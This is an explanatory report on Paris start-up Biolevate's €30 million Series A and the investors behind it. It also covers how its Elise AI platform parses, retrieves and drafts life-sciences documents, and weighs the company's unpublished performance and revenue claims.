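# Biolevate's €30 million Series A and the evidence for its life sciences AI

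## The company and its September 2026 funding round

Biolevate is a software company in Paris that sells artificial intelligence to drug makers. Its platform, Elise, searches and reads scientific literature, and drafts and checks the documents that a company must produce to test a medicine, win approval for it and persuade health systems to pay for it. Elise does this with agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as a search engine or a document reader. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces answers word by word.

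Axios first reported Biolevate's €30 million Series A on 21 September 2026, in *Biolevate raises $34.5 million* (Turner, 2026), and fuller accounts came out the next day. Orange Ventures, the venture capital arm of the French telecoms group Orange, co-led the round with RAISE France, the investment vehicle of the French entrepreneur Aymar Hénin. The other investors were the MSD Global Health Innovation Fund, which belongs to the American drug maker Merck & Co. (MSD outside the United States and Canada); Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris; and EQT Ventures, the venture capital firm that had led Biolevate's previous round. *Biolevate raises €30M Series A and opens Boston office for its life sciences AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Telecompaper's *Orange backs French life-sciences AI startup Biolevate* both list these five investors.

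### The documents between laboratory and patient

Before testing a new drug in people, a company writes up the laboratory and animal studies and asks a national authority for permission to begin. The request includes a protocol, which sets out who may take part in the trial, what dose they will receive, what the doctors will measure and how the statisticians will analyse it. The doctors running the trial also need a brochure on everything known about the drug, and the patients need a consent form they can understand. After the trial, the company submits a clinical study report to regulators with a full account of the methods and results. With its tables, patient listings and appendices, a single report can run to thousands of pages.

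The application to sell the drug comes next. American, European and Japanese regulators accept a common format in five parts: regional forms, summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical studies. The summaries condense the study reports. Regulators then send questions, and the company must answer each one in writing, with evidence, usually by a deadline.

Even after a drug is approved, many countries separately appraise whether it is worth paying for, in a process called health technology assessment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does this in England, and the Haute Autorité de Santé does it in France. The maker has to show how its drug compares with what doctors already prescribe. This often calls for a systematic literature review, which finds studies, selects them and extracts their data by rules fixed in advance. Two people commonly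 screen the same few thousand abstracts independently and then reconcile their choices. Once the drug is on sale, the maker also submits periodic safety reports.

Most of the slowness comes from keeping the documents consistent. Suppose a trial has 412 patients, and after the first draft of the study report the statisticians exclude two of them because a clinic enrolled them by mistake. The writer has to change 412 to 410 wherever it occurs and recheck every percentage that depended on it. The summaries, the proposed prescribing information and the payers' dossier need the same corrections, and other people may have written those sentences. If one of them misses a figure, a regulator may notice and ask about it. Each statement also needs traceability, meaning a link to the passage or table it came from, so that a reviewer can check it. Specialists in medicine, statistics, drug safety and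 law all comment on the drafts, and a company that files in several countries needs several versions. Nobody can write up the results until the trial's data are final, so much of this work falls between the end of the trial and the application, when delay is expensive because the patent is running down.

Investors saw a market in that work before Biolevate had many results to show. In *Announcing our Investment in Biolevate*, a post for EQT Ventures, Metghalchi, Cudonnec and Hobeika (2024) called the journey from research to patient care "costly, complex, and time-consuming". They pointed to staff shortages and believed that many healthcare organisations wanted to give their own scientists AI tools instead of relying only on outside research firms. They were explaining an investment they had just made, so their view of the demand is not independent.

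### Seed money, Series A and recurring revenue

A young technology company usually sells its shares in stages. Seed money is the early outside investment that pays for a first product and a small team, often before there are many customers. A Series A is the first large round of venture capital after that, in which investors buy newly issued shares. The company does not have to repay the money, but it gives up part of its ownership and usually some seats on its board. The investors are betting on the company's future, because they earn something only when they can sell their shares for more than they paid, typically after a takeover or a stock market listing. They expect many of their companies never to get that far.

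Biolevate reports that its annual recurring revenue rose 20-fold in twelve months, but it has not disclosed the starting figure. Annual recurring revenue, the figure investors in business software ask about most at this stage, is the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force on a given date. Ten customers who each pay €100,000 a year add up to €1 million. One-off fees, such as those for setting up the software, are excluded. The figure can be well above the money a company has received so far, because a contract signed yesterday counts for its full year.

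### The founders and the first €6 million

Joël Belafa, Nathan Chen, Anas Laaroussi and Antoine de Torcy founded Biolevate. Stanciuc describes the group as AI researchers and former engineers at Dataiku, a company with French roots that sells large organisations a platform for analysing data and building AI systems. Belafa, the chief executive, joined Dataiku in 2015 as an early employee, according to Metghalchi and colleagues, who had known Belafa for years. ai-Pulse's *Joel Belafa* (2025), a speaker's profile for a Paris AI conference, lists Director of Engineering among Belafa's posts there. De Torcy leads the core technology and learned industrial AI at Dataiku and at Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of engineering software, according to ai-Pulse's *Antoine De Torcy* (2025). Chen came from the medical industry. Metghalchi and colleagues mention Coloplast, a Danish maker of medical devices,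 and credit Chen with a feel for how users work and a wide network.

Sources disagree on whether Biolevate was founded in 2023 or 2024. Big Data Paris' *BIOLEVATE*, an exhibitor's profile in the company's own voice, and Artefact's *Biolevate*, a profile for another event, both give 2024. Both also describe a company born from "a collaboration between healthcare researchers and AI technologists", so they very probably draw on the same company text and count as one source. Vestbee's *French healthcare startup Biolevate secures €6M led by EQT Ventures* (2024) gives 2023 and names only Belafa and Chen as founders. Both dates could be right if two people began work in 2023 and registered a company the following year, though that is a guess. 2024 is the better date to use because it is the company's own. Either way, Biolevate was no more than about three years old when it raised its Series A.

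EQT Ventures led the €6 million seed round, which Biolevate announced on 26 November 2024. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, also took part, according to FinSMEs' *Biolevate Raises EUR 6M in Seed Funding*, and the company planned to spend the money on its product and on hiring. Individual investors included Mehdi Ghissassi, then head of product at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the co-founders of the company Zoi.

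At that point Biolevate's business was medical writing, which means producing the documents described above. Belafa told Startups Magazine that the platform would let people do this "at a much faster rate" while keeping the information accurate. Metghalchi and colleagues described a product that extracted information from documents, let several people edit a regulated document together with a record of every version, and searched outside literature alongside a customer's own files. Biolevate already had wider ambitions, though. The subtitle of Metghalchi and colleagues' post mentioned both medical writing and "Accelerating Healthcare Innovation", and Vestbee's account of the seed round mentioned drug discovery and personalised medicine.

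By the summer of 2026 the company had moved far in that direction. In June, Biolevate announced work with tools from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes AI models for biology (Drug Discovery Online, 2026). It wanted to better predict how non-coding RNA, which does not carry instructions for making proteins, folds and binds. It also planned to align parts of its own technology, called OCEAN, with NVIDIA's open models. Three months later, Stanciuc described a platform that covered early research, drug discovery, trials, regulatory submissions and health technology assessment.

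That is a very wide range of work for 50 people, and the two ends have little in common. A reader can check a drafted paragraph of a study report against its source tables in a few minutes. Testing a prediction about how an RNA molecule folds takes a laboratory experiment, and testing a promising drug target takes years of them. Good results at one end would be weak evidence about the other. Biolevate's patent applications add little evidence. Stanciuc reports that the company has prepared seven in various therapeutic areas and submitted two of them in Europe, but a company can file an application long before an examiner has decided whether the invention is new, let alone whether it is useful.

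### Terms of the round

Each of the two lead investors gained a board seat. Hénin became chairman, and Jérôme Berger, who heads group strategy and venture capital at Orange, also joined. The board of such a company typically appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and decides when to raise money again, so the chairman has real influence.

RAISE France shares part of its name with RAISE, a well-known Paris investment group that Clara Gaymard and Gonzague de Blignières founded in 2013. Stanciuc identifies RAISE France as the investment arm of Hénin, Biolevate's chairman, and mentions no tie to the other group. The identification comes from Biolevate itself. It is unclear how much money RAISE France manages and whether any of it belongs to people other than Hénin.

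Turner reports that the new money is primarily for growth in the United States. Tech.eu's *Biolevate lands €30M Series A to scale life sciences AI* (2026) describes the uses more broadly, as international expansion, product development and more customer deployments. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States is by far the largest market for medicines and many of the companies that might buy Elise have research or regulatory staff there.

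Stanciuc writes that Biolevate "has opened" a Boston office, and the headline also treats the opening as done, so the office was already open in September 2026, at least by the company's account. It is unlikely to have been large, since Biolevate had about 50 employees in all, most of them presumably in Paris. The company intends to double that number over the following year. Boston is a natural choice because the city and neighbouring Cambridge have one of the world's densest concentrations of drug companies and research hospitals.

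Biolevate did not disclose its valuation, which is the price that the investors put on the whole company. Nor did it publish the share of the company that they bought, or how they divided the €30 million between them. The first two of these are the same fact in different forms, because

valuation after the round = money invested ÷ share of the company sold.

The €30 million round valued Biolevate at €200 million, including the new money, if investors received 15% of the shares, €150 million if they received 20%, and €120 million if they received 25%. Series A investors often take a stake in that range, but the size of this one isn't public. An investor who pays 100 times a company's recurring revenue is betting almost entirely on future growth, while one who pays 15 times is relying much more on existing sales. Without the valuation and the revenue, outsiders can't tell how far this round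 reflects Biolevate's existing sales rather than expected growth.

### What the investors may want besides a return

Orange has the most visible commercial interest. Its business services division, Orange Business, will work with Biolevate through an affiliate, Enovalife, which advises pharmaceutical companies on clinical research, data and AI adoption. *Orange Boosts Life Science Portfolio With Biolevate Funding* (Robinson, 2026) lists the first three areas of work: automating the development of trial protocols, automating clinical study reports, and "regulatory bridging", which means adapting a company's documentation to the requirements of another jurisdiction. Biolevate will provide the software, while Enovalife contributes its existing customers and staff who know how a drug company's departments work.

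Those customer relationships may be worth as much to Biolevate as the money. Large drug companies buy slowly. They want to know where their data will sit, who will validate the software and whether the supplier will still exist in five years, and a start-up with 50 employees has difficulty reassuring them on the last point by itself. Claire Scotton, who runs healthcare and life sciences at Orange Business, told Robinson that the investment was "a natural extension" of what the division already does. In describing that work, she cited more than 3,000 healthcare organisations and the world's 30 largest pharmaceutical companies. These figures show Orange's reach but don't measure demand for Biolevate's software, since a company that trusts Orange with its networks may still write its study reports by other means.

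None of this is unusual for Orange Ventures. Orange Business' *At VivaTech, Orange unveils tangible results from its commitment to the French start-up and scale-up ecosystem* describes the fund's strategy as supporting the development of Orange's own "trust services", and lists health among the fields where it wants to invest more. In *Orange Ventures gets €250m more for AI and cybersecurity startups*, Dina (2026) reported in November that more than half of the fund's portfolio companies have partnership agreements with Orange. The portfolio of 40 active companies includes Dataiku, where Belafa and de Torcy used to work. Dina also reported a new allocation of €250 million for 2027 to 2032, which takes the fund's assets to nearly €500 million. Digital health remains one of its investment areas, though AI and cybersecurity will get more weight. Orange should therefore have money to join a later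 Biolevate round.

The two companies also knew each other well before the deal. Orange's website describes Future4care, a Paris accelerator for digital health start-ups, as a venture that Orange launched with Sanofi, Capgemini and Generali. Robinson reports that Future4care has supported Biolevate. A press photograph from 6 November 2025, in Imagelink Global's *Roland Lescure at the Future4Care Incubator for the French Tech*, shows Belafa in a group with Berger and Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, during a visit by government ministers to announce a new French Tech cohort. Biolevate was one of the companies chosen in 2025 for French Tech 2030, a state programme for technologies that the government considers important to French sovereignty. Ten months after the visit, Berger had a seat on Biolevate's board. This long acquaintance can mean that Orange understood the company it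 was investing in, but also that Biolevate reached its lead investor through a fairly small French circle, since Sanofi, which Biolevate names as a partner, helped to launch Future4care.

MSD's interest is different because it could be a customer as well as a shareholder. Drug makers produce large quantities of every kind of document that Elise can draft, though the accounts of the round don't establish that MSD uses the software. Funds like MSD's also let a large company watch a technology closely for the price of a small stake, and perhaps influence what the start-up builds next. The investment could complicate Biolevate's sales to MSD's competitors. Unpublished trial results are among the most sensitive things a drug company owns, and competitors may ask what MSD's fund can see before they load their own results into Elise. A minority shareholder normally has no access to customers' files,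 and contracts can rule it out, but Biolevate's sales team will have to explain this repeatedly.

EQT Ventures already owned part of Biolevate, and investing again limited the dilution of its stake. Outsiders may find its decision mildly encouraging, since it had seen the company from inside for almost two years. But an early investor also benefits when a new round goes well, because the price of the new shares sets the book value of its existing ones. Station F has a simpler motive, since successful start-ups make its campus more attractive. No commercial tie between Hénin's other interests and Biolevate has come to light. As chairman, Hénin will be more involved in the company than a passive shareholder.

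These interests affect how much weight the investors' statements about the software deserve. Scotton told Robinson that Biolevate "stood out" because its technology offers trusted and governed workflows as well as AI performance. Orange also originated a claim that the technology makes some pharmaceutical processes up to 50% faster. Orange Business now earns more if drug companies agree with Scotton. He may well be right, and a group that plans to sell a product has good reason to examine it first, but any checks Orange or MSD made before investing are private. Their investment shows that they expect the product to sell, but it is much weaker evidence that the product is accurate.

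### How large the round is

Biolevate has raised €36 million, including a €6 million seed round in November 2024. Tech.eu's funding database entry, *Biolevate*, lists no other earlier round, so the total appears to include all investment. Any public grants or loans would be additional.

Biolevate's round was large for France in September 2026, but not extraordinary. FrenchWeb's *HighLife, Biolevate, Wealthcome* (2026) counted 14 French deals between 19 and 25 September, worth almost €189 million together. Biolevate's €30 million was about 16% of that total and more than four times the median deal of close to €7 million. It was the week's second-largest round, after the more than €80 million raised by HighLife, a medical device company. Without HighLife, Biolevate's share rises to about 28%. FrenchWeb's editors concluded from the week's deals that investors no longer pay for AI as a general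 promise and want to see it applied to a particular trade. Biolevate fits that description well, though 14 deals may be too few to generalise from.

How long the money lasts depends mainly on wages. If an employee costs €120,000 a year, including salary, employer's social contributions, office space and computing, a staff of 100 costs €12 million a year and €30 million lasts two and a half years. The €120,000 is a round number for illustration, as Biolevate has not published a figure. The money would last longer than that because the company will not start with 100 people. If it grows steadily from 50 to 100 over the first year, it will average 75 people and spend €9 million that year. The remaining €21 million would cover another 21 months with a staff of 100, until the middle of 2029.

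Hiring in Boston would make the funding run out sooner, since American salaries for engineers and regulatory specialists are much higher. If 25 of the 100 employees worked there at €220,000 each and the other 75 remained at €120,000, the yearly cost would be €14.5 million. At full staffing, the €30 million would last a little over two years. Subscription income would extend that, but Biolevate has not released the revenue figure needed to estimate by how much.

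The €6 million seed round offers a rough check on the assumed cost of €120,000 per employee per year. At that rate, it would pay for about 27 people over the 22 months between the two funding announcements, which is plausible for a company that started small, grew to 50 employees and had some paying customers along the way. By the same arithmetic, Biolevate will probably be talking to investors again in 2028.

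## How the software works

Elise works mainly on documents that a customer already holds, such as study reports and published papers. Staff can use it directly, and engineers can connect it to other software through a programming interface, a set of commands that one program sends to another. The interface's specification is public, and it is a better guide to Elise than a brochure because customers' programs depend on its accuracy.

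API Evangelist, a website that catalogues programming interfaces (APIs), lists nine for Biolevate, with 52 operations in all. They cover document stores, files, collections of files, questions, data extraction, searches for similar documents, and agents. Biolevate also publishes a kit for Python programmers and a command-line tool, `ozk`. DepScope, which tracks software packages, listed version 0.5.1 of the Python kit in February 2026. A version number below 1 usually means that details may still change. The kit's licence lets anyone reuse its code, but does not cover Elise itself.

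A specification describes the software's inputs and outputs, but not how Elise reads a table, ranks passages or instructs its language models. *From data extraction to analysis* (2025), by Gobin, Gosnat and colleagues, all at Biolevate, explains a little of this, but only for the December 2024 version.

### From files to searchable text

Elise connects to cloud storage from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as SharePoint, file-transfer servers and local disks. When a customer adds a document, Elise creates its own record of the file and indexes the contents for searching, according to API Evangelist's *Biolevate Files API*. A customer who replaces a draft in SharePoint with a corrected version might need to use a separate command to reindex the file, because Elise's answers may be based on the old text until then. It is unclear whether Elise detects such changes by itself.

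Elise also computes ontologies for each file. An ontology is a vocabulary that records how terms relate. For example, it can record that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, so that a search for one can find the other. It is unclear which vocabularies Elise uses.

Before any of this, software has to turn the document into text, a step called parsing. This is difficult with a PDF, which mostly stores instructions for placing characters at particular points on a page. It often has no record that twelve numbers form a table, or that a heading applies to the column beneath it, so the parser has to infer this from the layout. A scanned page is harder still, because it contains only an image. Biolevate wrote its own parser, Matsu. In the company's preliminary test, Matsu's output was closer to the reference text than that of three rivals, but still far from matching it.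 In an account of the 2024 seed round, BeBeez listed computer vision, which would help with scans, among Elise's technologies.

Here is an invented table of patients who left a migraine trial early:

| Reason for leaving | Placebo | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Pregnancy | | 1 | 2 |

The placebo cell in the bottom row is blank. A parser that drops blank cells will move the other numbers one place to the left, so the placebo group appears to have one pregnancy, the low-dose group two and the high-dose group none. The result looks plausible, and every number in it appears in the original.

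Every later step uses the parsed text. A search finds the shifted row, the language model copies its numbers into an answer, and a drafted report repeats them. A better language model would not help much unless it also received an image of the page, because the parsed text has lost the information about the columns. In a June press release, Biolevate (2026) mentioned "multimodal evidence extraction", which suggests that Elise uses images for at least some tasks.

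Even rare parsing errors can affect several trials in a review. Suppose a review extracts 12 numbers from each of 40 trials, and the parser places each number correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 numbers from a trial are right is 0.99¹², or about 89%. On average, about five of the 480 numbers will be wrong, spread over four or five trials. Real errors tend to cluster, since a parser that misreads one row of a table often misreads the rest. The same number of errors would then affect fewer trials, with more wrong numbers in each.

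Graphs cause a different problem because the document may not give exact values. Gobin and colleagues asked Elise for two figures from a Kaplan–Meier curve showing the share of leukaemia patients who, over time, had not relapsed, died or had another such event. The correct values at 60 months were 37% and 44%. Elise gave 40% and 50%, and indicated a margin of error. That margin is useful to someone reading the answer, but it can easily be lost when the 50% is put in a table with exact figures.

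### Finding passages and answering from them

A language model on its own answers from patterns learned in training. Its training data doesn't include a customer's unpublished trial, and the model can produce a fluent statement that has no source. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces both problems by first finding relevant passages and then giving them to the model with the question. Gobin and colleagues recommend the method and describe Elise as combining language processing with retrieval, but give no details of its settings.

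In the usual form, software cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same to the question and then compares it with the passages, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. To get q · p, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. For example, with two numbers per vector instead of the usual hundreds, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against one at (1, 0). Many systems then use a slower, more accurate model to reorder the best candidates. The top few passages go into the language model's input, with an instruction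 to answer only from them.

The cut-off is a weak point. If the software passes on ten passages and the one that matters ranks eleventh, the model cannot use it and may well answer from the other ten. Cutting up documents can also separate a table from the footnote explaining that its numbers exclude patients who left early.

Elise can return results in several forms. A question-answering job returns an answer, while an extraction job fills in named items, such as a study's sponsor. Biolevate also offers what it calls multi-dimensional extraction, which follows a structure the customer defines and can produce a table, such as one with a row for each treatment group. The jobs run in the background, so a program can submit several hundred papers and collect the results later.

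### Agents

A single round of retrieval suits a question whose answer is in one place. Agents are better suited to tasks in which each step depends on what earlier steps found. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them, such as a search for particular words. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. For example, if a trial's patient count drops from 412 to 410, an agent could search the summary for the old figure, check it against the list of exclusions and propose a correction.

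This flexibility means that an early mistake, such as opening an old version of the list, affects every later step, and that the same task may take a different route on a second run. That is awkward in regulated work, where a company may have to show how it arrived at a result.

A customer starts an agent job in Elise by sending text, files and optional settings for the language model, according to API Evangelist's *Biolevate Agent API*. One command starts the job, and the other five list jobs or fetch a job's status, inputs, results and annotations. The annotations appear to hold the links to source passages. Since they have their own command, a tool built on Elise could show people answers without the evidence. API Evangelist also lists a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets AI assistants use other software. Another company's assistant could use Elise this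 way and also leave out the source links.

Biolevate claims that it can run 100,000 agents at once, but it does not appear to have published how they divide the work or check one another. IQVIA, a large American company that runs clinical trials for drug makers and sells health data, gives more detail about a competing product. *IQVIA Literature AI Platform for Scientific Literature Reviews* (Katevatis, 2026) describes six agents. An orchestrator deals with the user and coordinates the others. A researcher agent refines the question and writes the search, and a searcher runs it on a large collection of papers. A screener then recommends which papers to include, with reasons and a confidence score. An extractor collects the data, and an insights generator writes a summary with citations. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Biolevate's Elise may work quite differently.

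IQVIA's searcher is deterministic, so the same search of the same collection returns the same papers. A language model helps write the search terms, but a person can read them and run them again. If a model picked papers afresh each time, another team could not repeat the search, and repeatability is a main aim of a systematic review. Early mistakes can still affect later steps. If the researcher agent leaves out an important synonym, the screener will never receive the papers that use it.

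### Which language models Elise runs on

Biolevate does not appear to have named the models that Elise runs on. Gobin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 Preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade answers in their test. They wrote that none of the three had played any part in developing, training or fine-tuning Elise. Elise therefore probably did not run on them at the time, though Biolevate may well have changed its models since.

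In the June press release, Biolevate reported that it fine-tunes its agents on NVIDIA hardware. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. A company that does this itself needs its own copy of the model, so at least part of Elise probably runs on models that anyone can download or that Biolevate trained. The NVIDIA open models planned for OCEAN, including the Nemotron family, are meant for drug discovery, so they don't show which models Elise uses.

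Customers have practical reasons to ask which model Elise uses and who hosts it. The model affects accuracy, and if another company hosts it, confidential trial results may have to leave Biolevate's servers. A customer that has tested Elise thoroughly may also need to repeat the tests whenever Biolevate replaces the model.

### A literature review from start to finish

Suppose a drug maker has to compare its new migraine drug with existing ones for a health technology assessment. The example and its numbers are invented. API Evangelist lists systematic literature reviews among Elise's intended uses, but which of Elise's functions matches each step is partly inferred from the programming interface.

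The reviewers first define the question. They want trials that compare any preventive drug with placebo in adults who have at least four migraine days a month, and that report the change in monthly migraine days after 12 weeks. An agent could draft these rules, but the reviewers have to settle them because every later choice depends on them.

Next, the reviewers search for studies. Elise can look in outside bibliographic databases for papers similar to one the customer already has. This is a good way to find stray studies but a poor main search for a systematic review, which needs a written list of search terms others can reuse. The reviewers check that the list includes older names for the drugs and that the search finds several trials they already know about. Their search returns 3,000 records.

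None of the nine interfaces is specifically for screening, so Elise presumably does it by applying the inclusion rules to each abstract as questions. It selects 150 papers for full reading and rejects 2,850. Reviewers can discard a wrongly included paper in a few minutes, but they may never see a wrongly rejected one, so they read a random sample of 300 rejected abstracts. Finding no mistakes in the sample would not rule out mistakes in the rest. If the rejects contained 25 relevant papers, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

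The customer puts the 150 papers into one of its document stores, and Elise parses and indexes them. Someone should check that all 150 produced readable text, since a scanned paper can produce an empty or garbled file. After reading the papers, the reviewers keep 40 trials.

They then define the table they want, with one row for each treatment group and columns for the drug, dose, number of patients, change in migraine days and its standard deviation, which measures how much patients varied. Elise fills in the table and links the entries to their sources. A reviewer checks each number, along with its group, time point and unit, against the original page, because the extracted text may contain parsing errors. A common error is to enter the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, instead of the standard deviation. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth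 of the standard deviation, so the mistake makes the result look ten times as precise as it was. At 30 seconds each, checking 480 numbers takes four hours. Blank cells take longer, because the reviewer has to search the paper for a number that Elise may have missed.

Elise can draft the text from there. Biolevate's brochure lists templates for publications and clinical study reports, and Artefact's profile of the company says the software can check a document against a list of required items. Editors need to check the draft's wording as well as its numbers, since a sentence can overstate a finding even when its figures are correct.

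Finally, a person signs off on the result. Stanciuc reports that this is still necessary for every output. None of the six commands for agent jobs records an approval, so sign-off probably happens in Elise's own editor or in the customer's document system. For some documents, the signature also carries legal duties.

### What a source link guarantees

A good source link guarantees that a passage exists in a particular file and lets a reader reach it in seconds, which exposes some bad errors. When Gobin and colleagues asked several tools for a paper's DOI, the code that identifies a publication, ChatGPT gave one that was not in the document but came from an outside source. A reviewer who expected a link to the document would have noticed at once that it was missing. The guarantee holds only if the software stores the location of each passage when it retrieves it, because a language model that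 writes its own references can make them up.

The passage may be real and still not support the statement. In an invented example, a paper reports that monthly migraine days fell from 9.0 to 4.1, and the software enters the reduction as 4.1 instead of 4.9. A reviewer who clicks the link and looks for "4.1" will find it and may approve the entry.

A figure can also be correct but describe the wrong patients. Suppose, in another invented case, that a drug cut migraine days by 4.9 across a whole trial but by only 2.8 among patients whose earlier treatment had failed. The drug maker is seeking payment only for the second group, but the table gives 4.9, with a link to the right paper. Such errors are easy to make in large tables, where the software has to find both the right row and the right column. Elise can do this at least some of the time. Gobin and colleagues asked five tools for a hazard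 ratio, which compares how quickly the disease worsened or patients died under two treatments. They wanted the ratio for teenagers in a lymphoma trial, and only Elise found it.

Missing studies are the hardest errors to catch. In a last invented example, Elise drafts the sentence "The drug reduces migraine in adolescents" and links it to a trial of 90 adolescents that found that benefit. A trial of 400 adolescents found no benefit, but the customer's only copy is a scan that the parser could not read. A reviewer could click on every link in the draft without learning that the larger trial exists. A sentence such as "no trial reported a death" is just as hard to check, because it has no passage to link to. In both cases the reviewer has to check the search terms, the rejected abstracts and the list of files that Elise failed to index.

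## The performance and growth figures given by the company and its investors

Biolevate released most of the published figures about its performance with the September 2026 round, and Stanciuc reports them as the company's claims. Orange supplied one more, about time to market. Neither company appears to have published a method for any of these figures.

### Literature reviews 16 times faster

Biolevate claims that Elise makes literature reviews and evidence synthesis (combining the findings of several studies) 16 times faster. It is unclear whether the company measured calendar days or hours of staff time, which can differ a lot because a review may wait weeks for someone's comments. Biolevate also doesn't say what it compared Elise with. Two people who each screen every abstract spend about twice as many hours on it as one person would, so Elise would look about twice as fast when compared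 with two people.

Even if the figure is right, it applies to one part of a longer process. Suppose a dossier for a health technology assessment takes 100 days, and the literature review takes 20 of them. At 16 times the speed, the review takes 1.25 days and the dossier 81.25 days, a saving of 18.75%. If people then need five days to check the result, the dossier takes 86.25 days. The review takes 6.25 days, so it is only 3.2 times faster than before. In general,

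new total = old total − old review time + (old review time ÷ speed-up) + checking time.

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part originally took. Software that finished the review instantly would still leave 80 days of other work. Within the review, reducing the checking time soon helps more than making the software faster. In this example, doubling the software's speed-up from 16 to 32 times would make the whole review 3.6 times faster instead of 3.2, while halving the checking time would make it 5.3 times faster. This assumes that the rest of the dossier has to wait for the review. If a longer task is running alongside it, a faster review may not bring the finish date forward.

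IQVIA's claims for its competing platform are easier to check because they cover individual steps of a review. Katevatis reports that customers cut manual screening effort by more than 90% with 100% recall, meaning the software found every relevant study, and cut manual data extraction effort by 70%. These are also a vendor's figures, but a customer could test them by recording the hours spent on each step. They imply a much smaller overall gain than 16-fold. If a review used to take 40 hours of screening, 30 of extraction and 30 of other work, those cuts would reduce the total from 100 hours to about 43, making the review 2.3 times faster.

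IQVIA also advertises a larger figure, results "up to 26X faster", in *Cut Scientific Literature Review Time from Months to Days*. The figure comes from a large drug company that completed 26 reviews in the time one used to take. It measures output, since 26 reviews running side by side could each take as long as before. IQVIA also reports that its software found 97 relevant studies that human reviewers had missed, in two projects with more than 2,500 abstracts. If people miss that many, 100% recall measured against a human list does not mean that the software found everything.

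Biolevate could let others check its own figure by publishing data from perhaps ten completed reviews. For each review, it would need to give the hours spent on every step, including checking, with and without Elise, and the number of relevant studies each method missed.

### Regulatory intelligence and 100,000 agents

Regulatory intelligence means tracking drug regulators' rules and decisions and working out how they affect a product. Biolevate claims to make this work 80% more efficient, but hasn't specified whether that means 80% less time or 80% more work per hour. If an analyst spends ten hours a week on it, the first would reduce that to two hours and the second to about 5.6. Biolevate also hasn't specified which countries and types of rule the figure covers.

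Hours saved are also an incomplete measure, because an analyst can save time by overlooking a new safety warning. In a fair test, specialists would review everything that a few regulators published in one quarter and mark the items that affect a particular drug. Biolevate could then report how many of those items Elise found, how many false alarms it raised and how long people spent sorting them out.

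Biolevate's claim that it can run 100,000 agents at once is about capacity, and its significance depends on what counts as an agent. If each of Elise's background jobs counts as one, asking 40 questions about each of 2,500 papers would take 100,000 agents, and a company can handle that many largely by renting more computers. Running 100,000 agents that each search, read and draft for an hour would be far more impressive. It's also unclear whether any customer has used that many. A log from a real project would resolve most of this if it recorded the peak number of agents, their average running time, the share that failed and the cost.

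A customer may have little use for that capacity, because a person still has to sign off on the outputs. Checking 100,000 outputs at 30 seconds each would take one person 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. Most customers would check a sample instead, which is reasonable only if they know roughly how often Elise is wrong.

### Orange's figure for time to market

Robinson reports Orange's claim that Biolevate's technology already delivers "up to 50% faster time-to-market for selected pharmaceutical processes". The wording is odd because only products have a time to market. Sanofi's *VivaTech 2026* (2026), a page about the French drug maker's own AI projects, notes that the path from discovery to patient can take more than a decade. Biolevate is about three years old at most, so it is unlikely to have helped any drug through that whole path. Orange presumably means single steps,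 such as writing a study report. Cutting that step from 12 weeks to six would shorten a ten-year path by only a little over 1%. Six more weeks of sales under patent can still be worth a lot to the maker of a successful drug.

The words "up to" and "selected" weaken the claim further. If five processes became 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50% faster, the average gain would be 20%, and "up to 50%" would still be true. Orange has not named the processes or the customers.

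Earlier descriptions of Biolevate treated faster access to the market as an aim. An undated Biolevate leaflet gives it as the company's mission, and EQT Ventures' *AI-Assisted Healthcare Innovation* mentions bringing treatments "to market faster", but neither includes a figure. Orange could support its claim that market access is already faster by publishing dates. For study reports, it could publish when the trial's data became final and when the company finished the report, both for every project that used Elise and for similar projects that did not.

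### The missing case studies

No customer appears to have published a case study of Elise that explains how it measured the results. The closest is *Biolevate*, a marketing page in which the software developer Citrusbug describes building an AI platform for Biolevate over six months. Citrusbug claims 50% faster research cycles and a 60% reduction in manual data processing, but doesn't name a user, give a baseline or state how many projects it measured. These figures deserve almost no weight because Citrusbug is advertising its own work and Biolevate does not appear to have confirmed them.

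Sanofi, which Biolevate counts as a customer, reports "more than 95% accuracy" and much shorter review times for its AI literature review tool. Sanofi does not name the tool's supplier, so these results may not be for Elise. The accuracy figure would be hard to interpret even if the tool were Elise. If 140 of 3,000 abstracts are relevant, software that rejects all 3,000 will be 95.3% accurate but find none of the relevant ones. Sanofi may well have measured something more demanding, such as the share of extracted numbers that were correct.

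### Revenue and customers

A business whose annual recurring revenue has risen 20-fold can still be very small, or it can be fairly substantial. The table below applies that growth to three invented starting points. The third column assumes exactly 12 customers, and the last assumes that investors valued Biolevate at €150 million, a figure that is also invented.

| Recurring revenue a year earlier | After a 20-fold rise | Average per customer | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
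|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €1 million | €83,000 | 150 |
| €250,000 | €5 million | €417,000 | 30 |
| €500,000 | €10 million | €833,000 | 15 |

One small contract could account for the €50,000. If a staff of 100 costs €12 million a year, €1 million of revenue would cover one month of that cost and €5 million would cover five. The number of customers is little help in choosing between the rows, since a large drug company might pay any of these averages for software it uses widely. A company with €10 million in revenue would have good reason to advertise it, but private companies also keep such figures from competitors.

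Accounting rules do not define annual recurring revenue, and some companies include paid trials or contracts for services that have not started yet. Biolevate would need to publish its starting figure, how it defines the term and, preferably, the share that comes from its largest customer.

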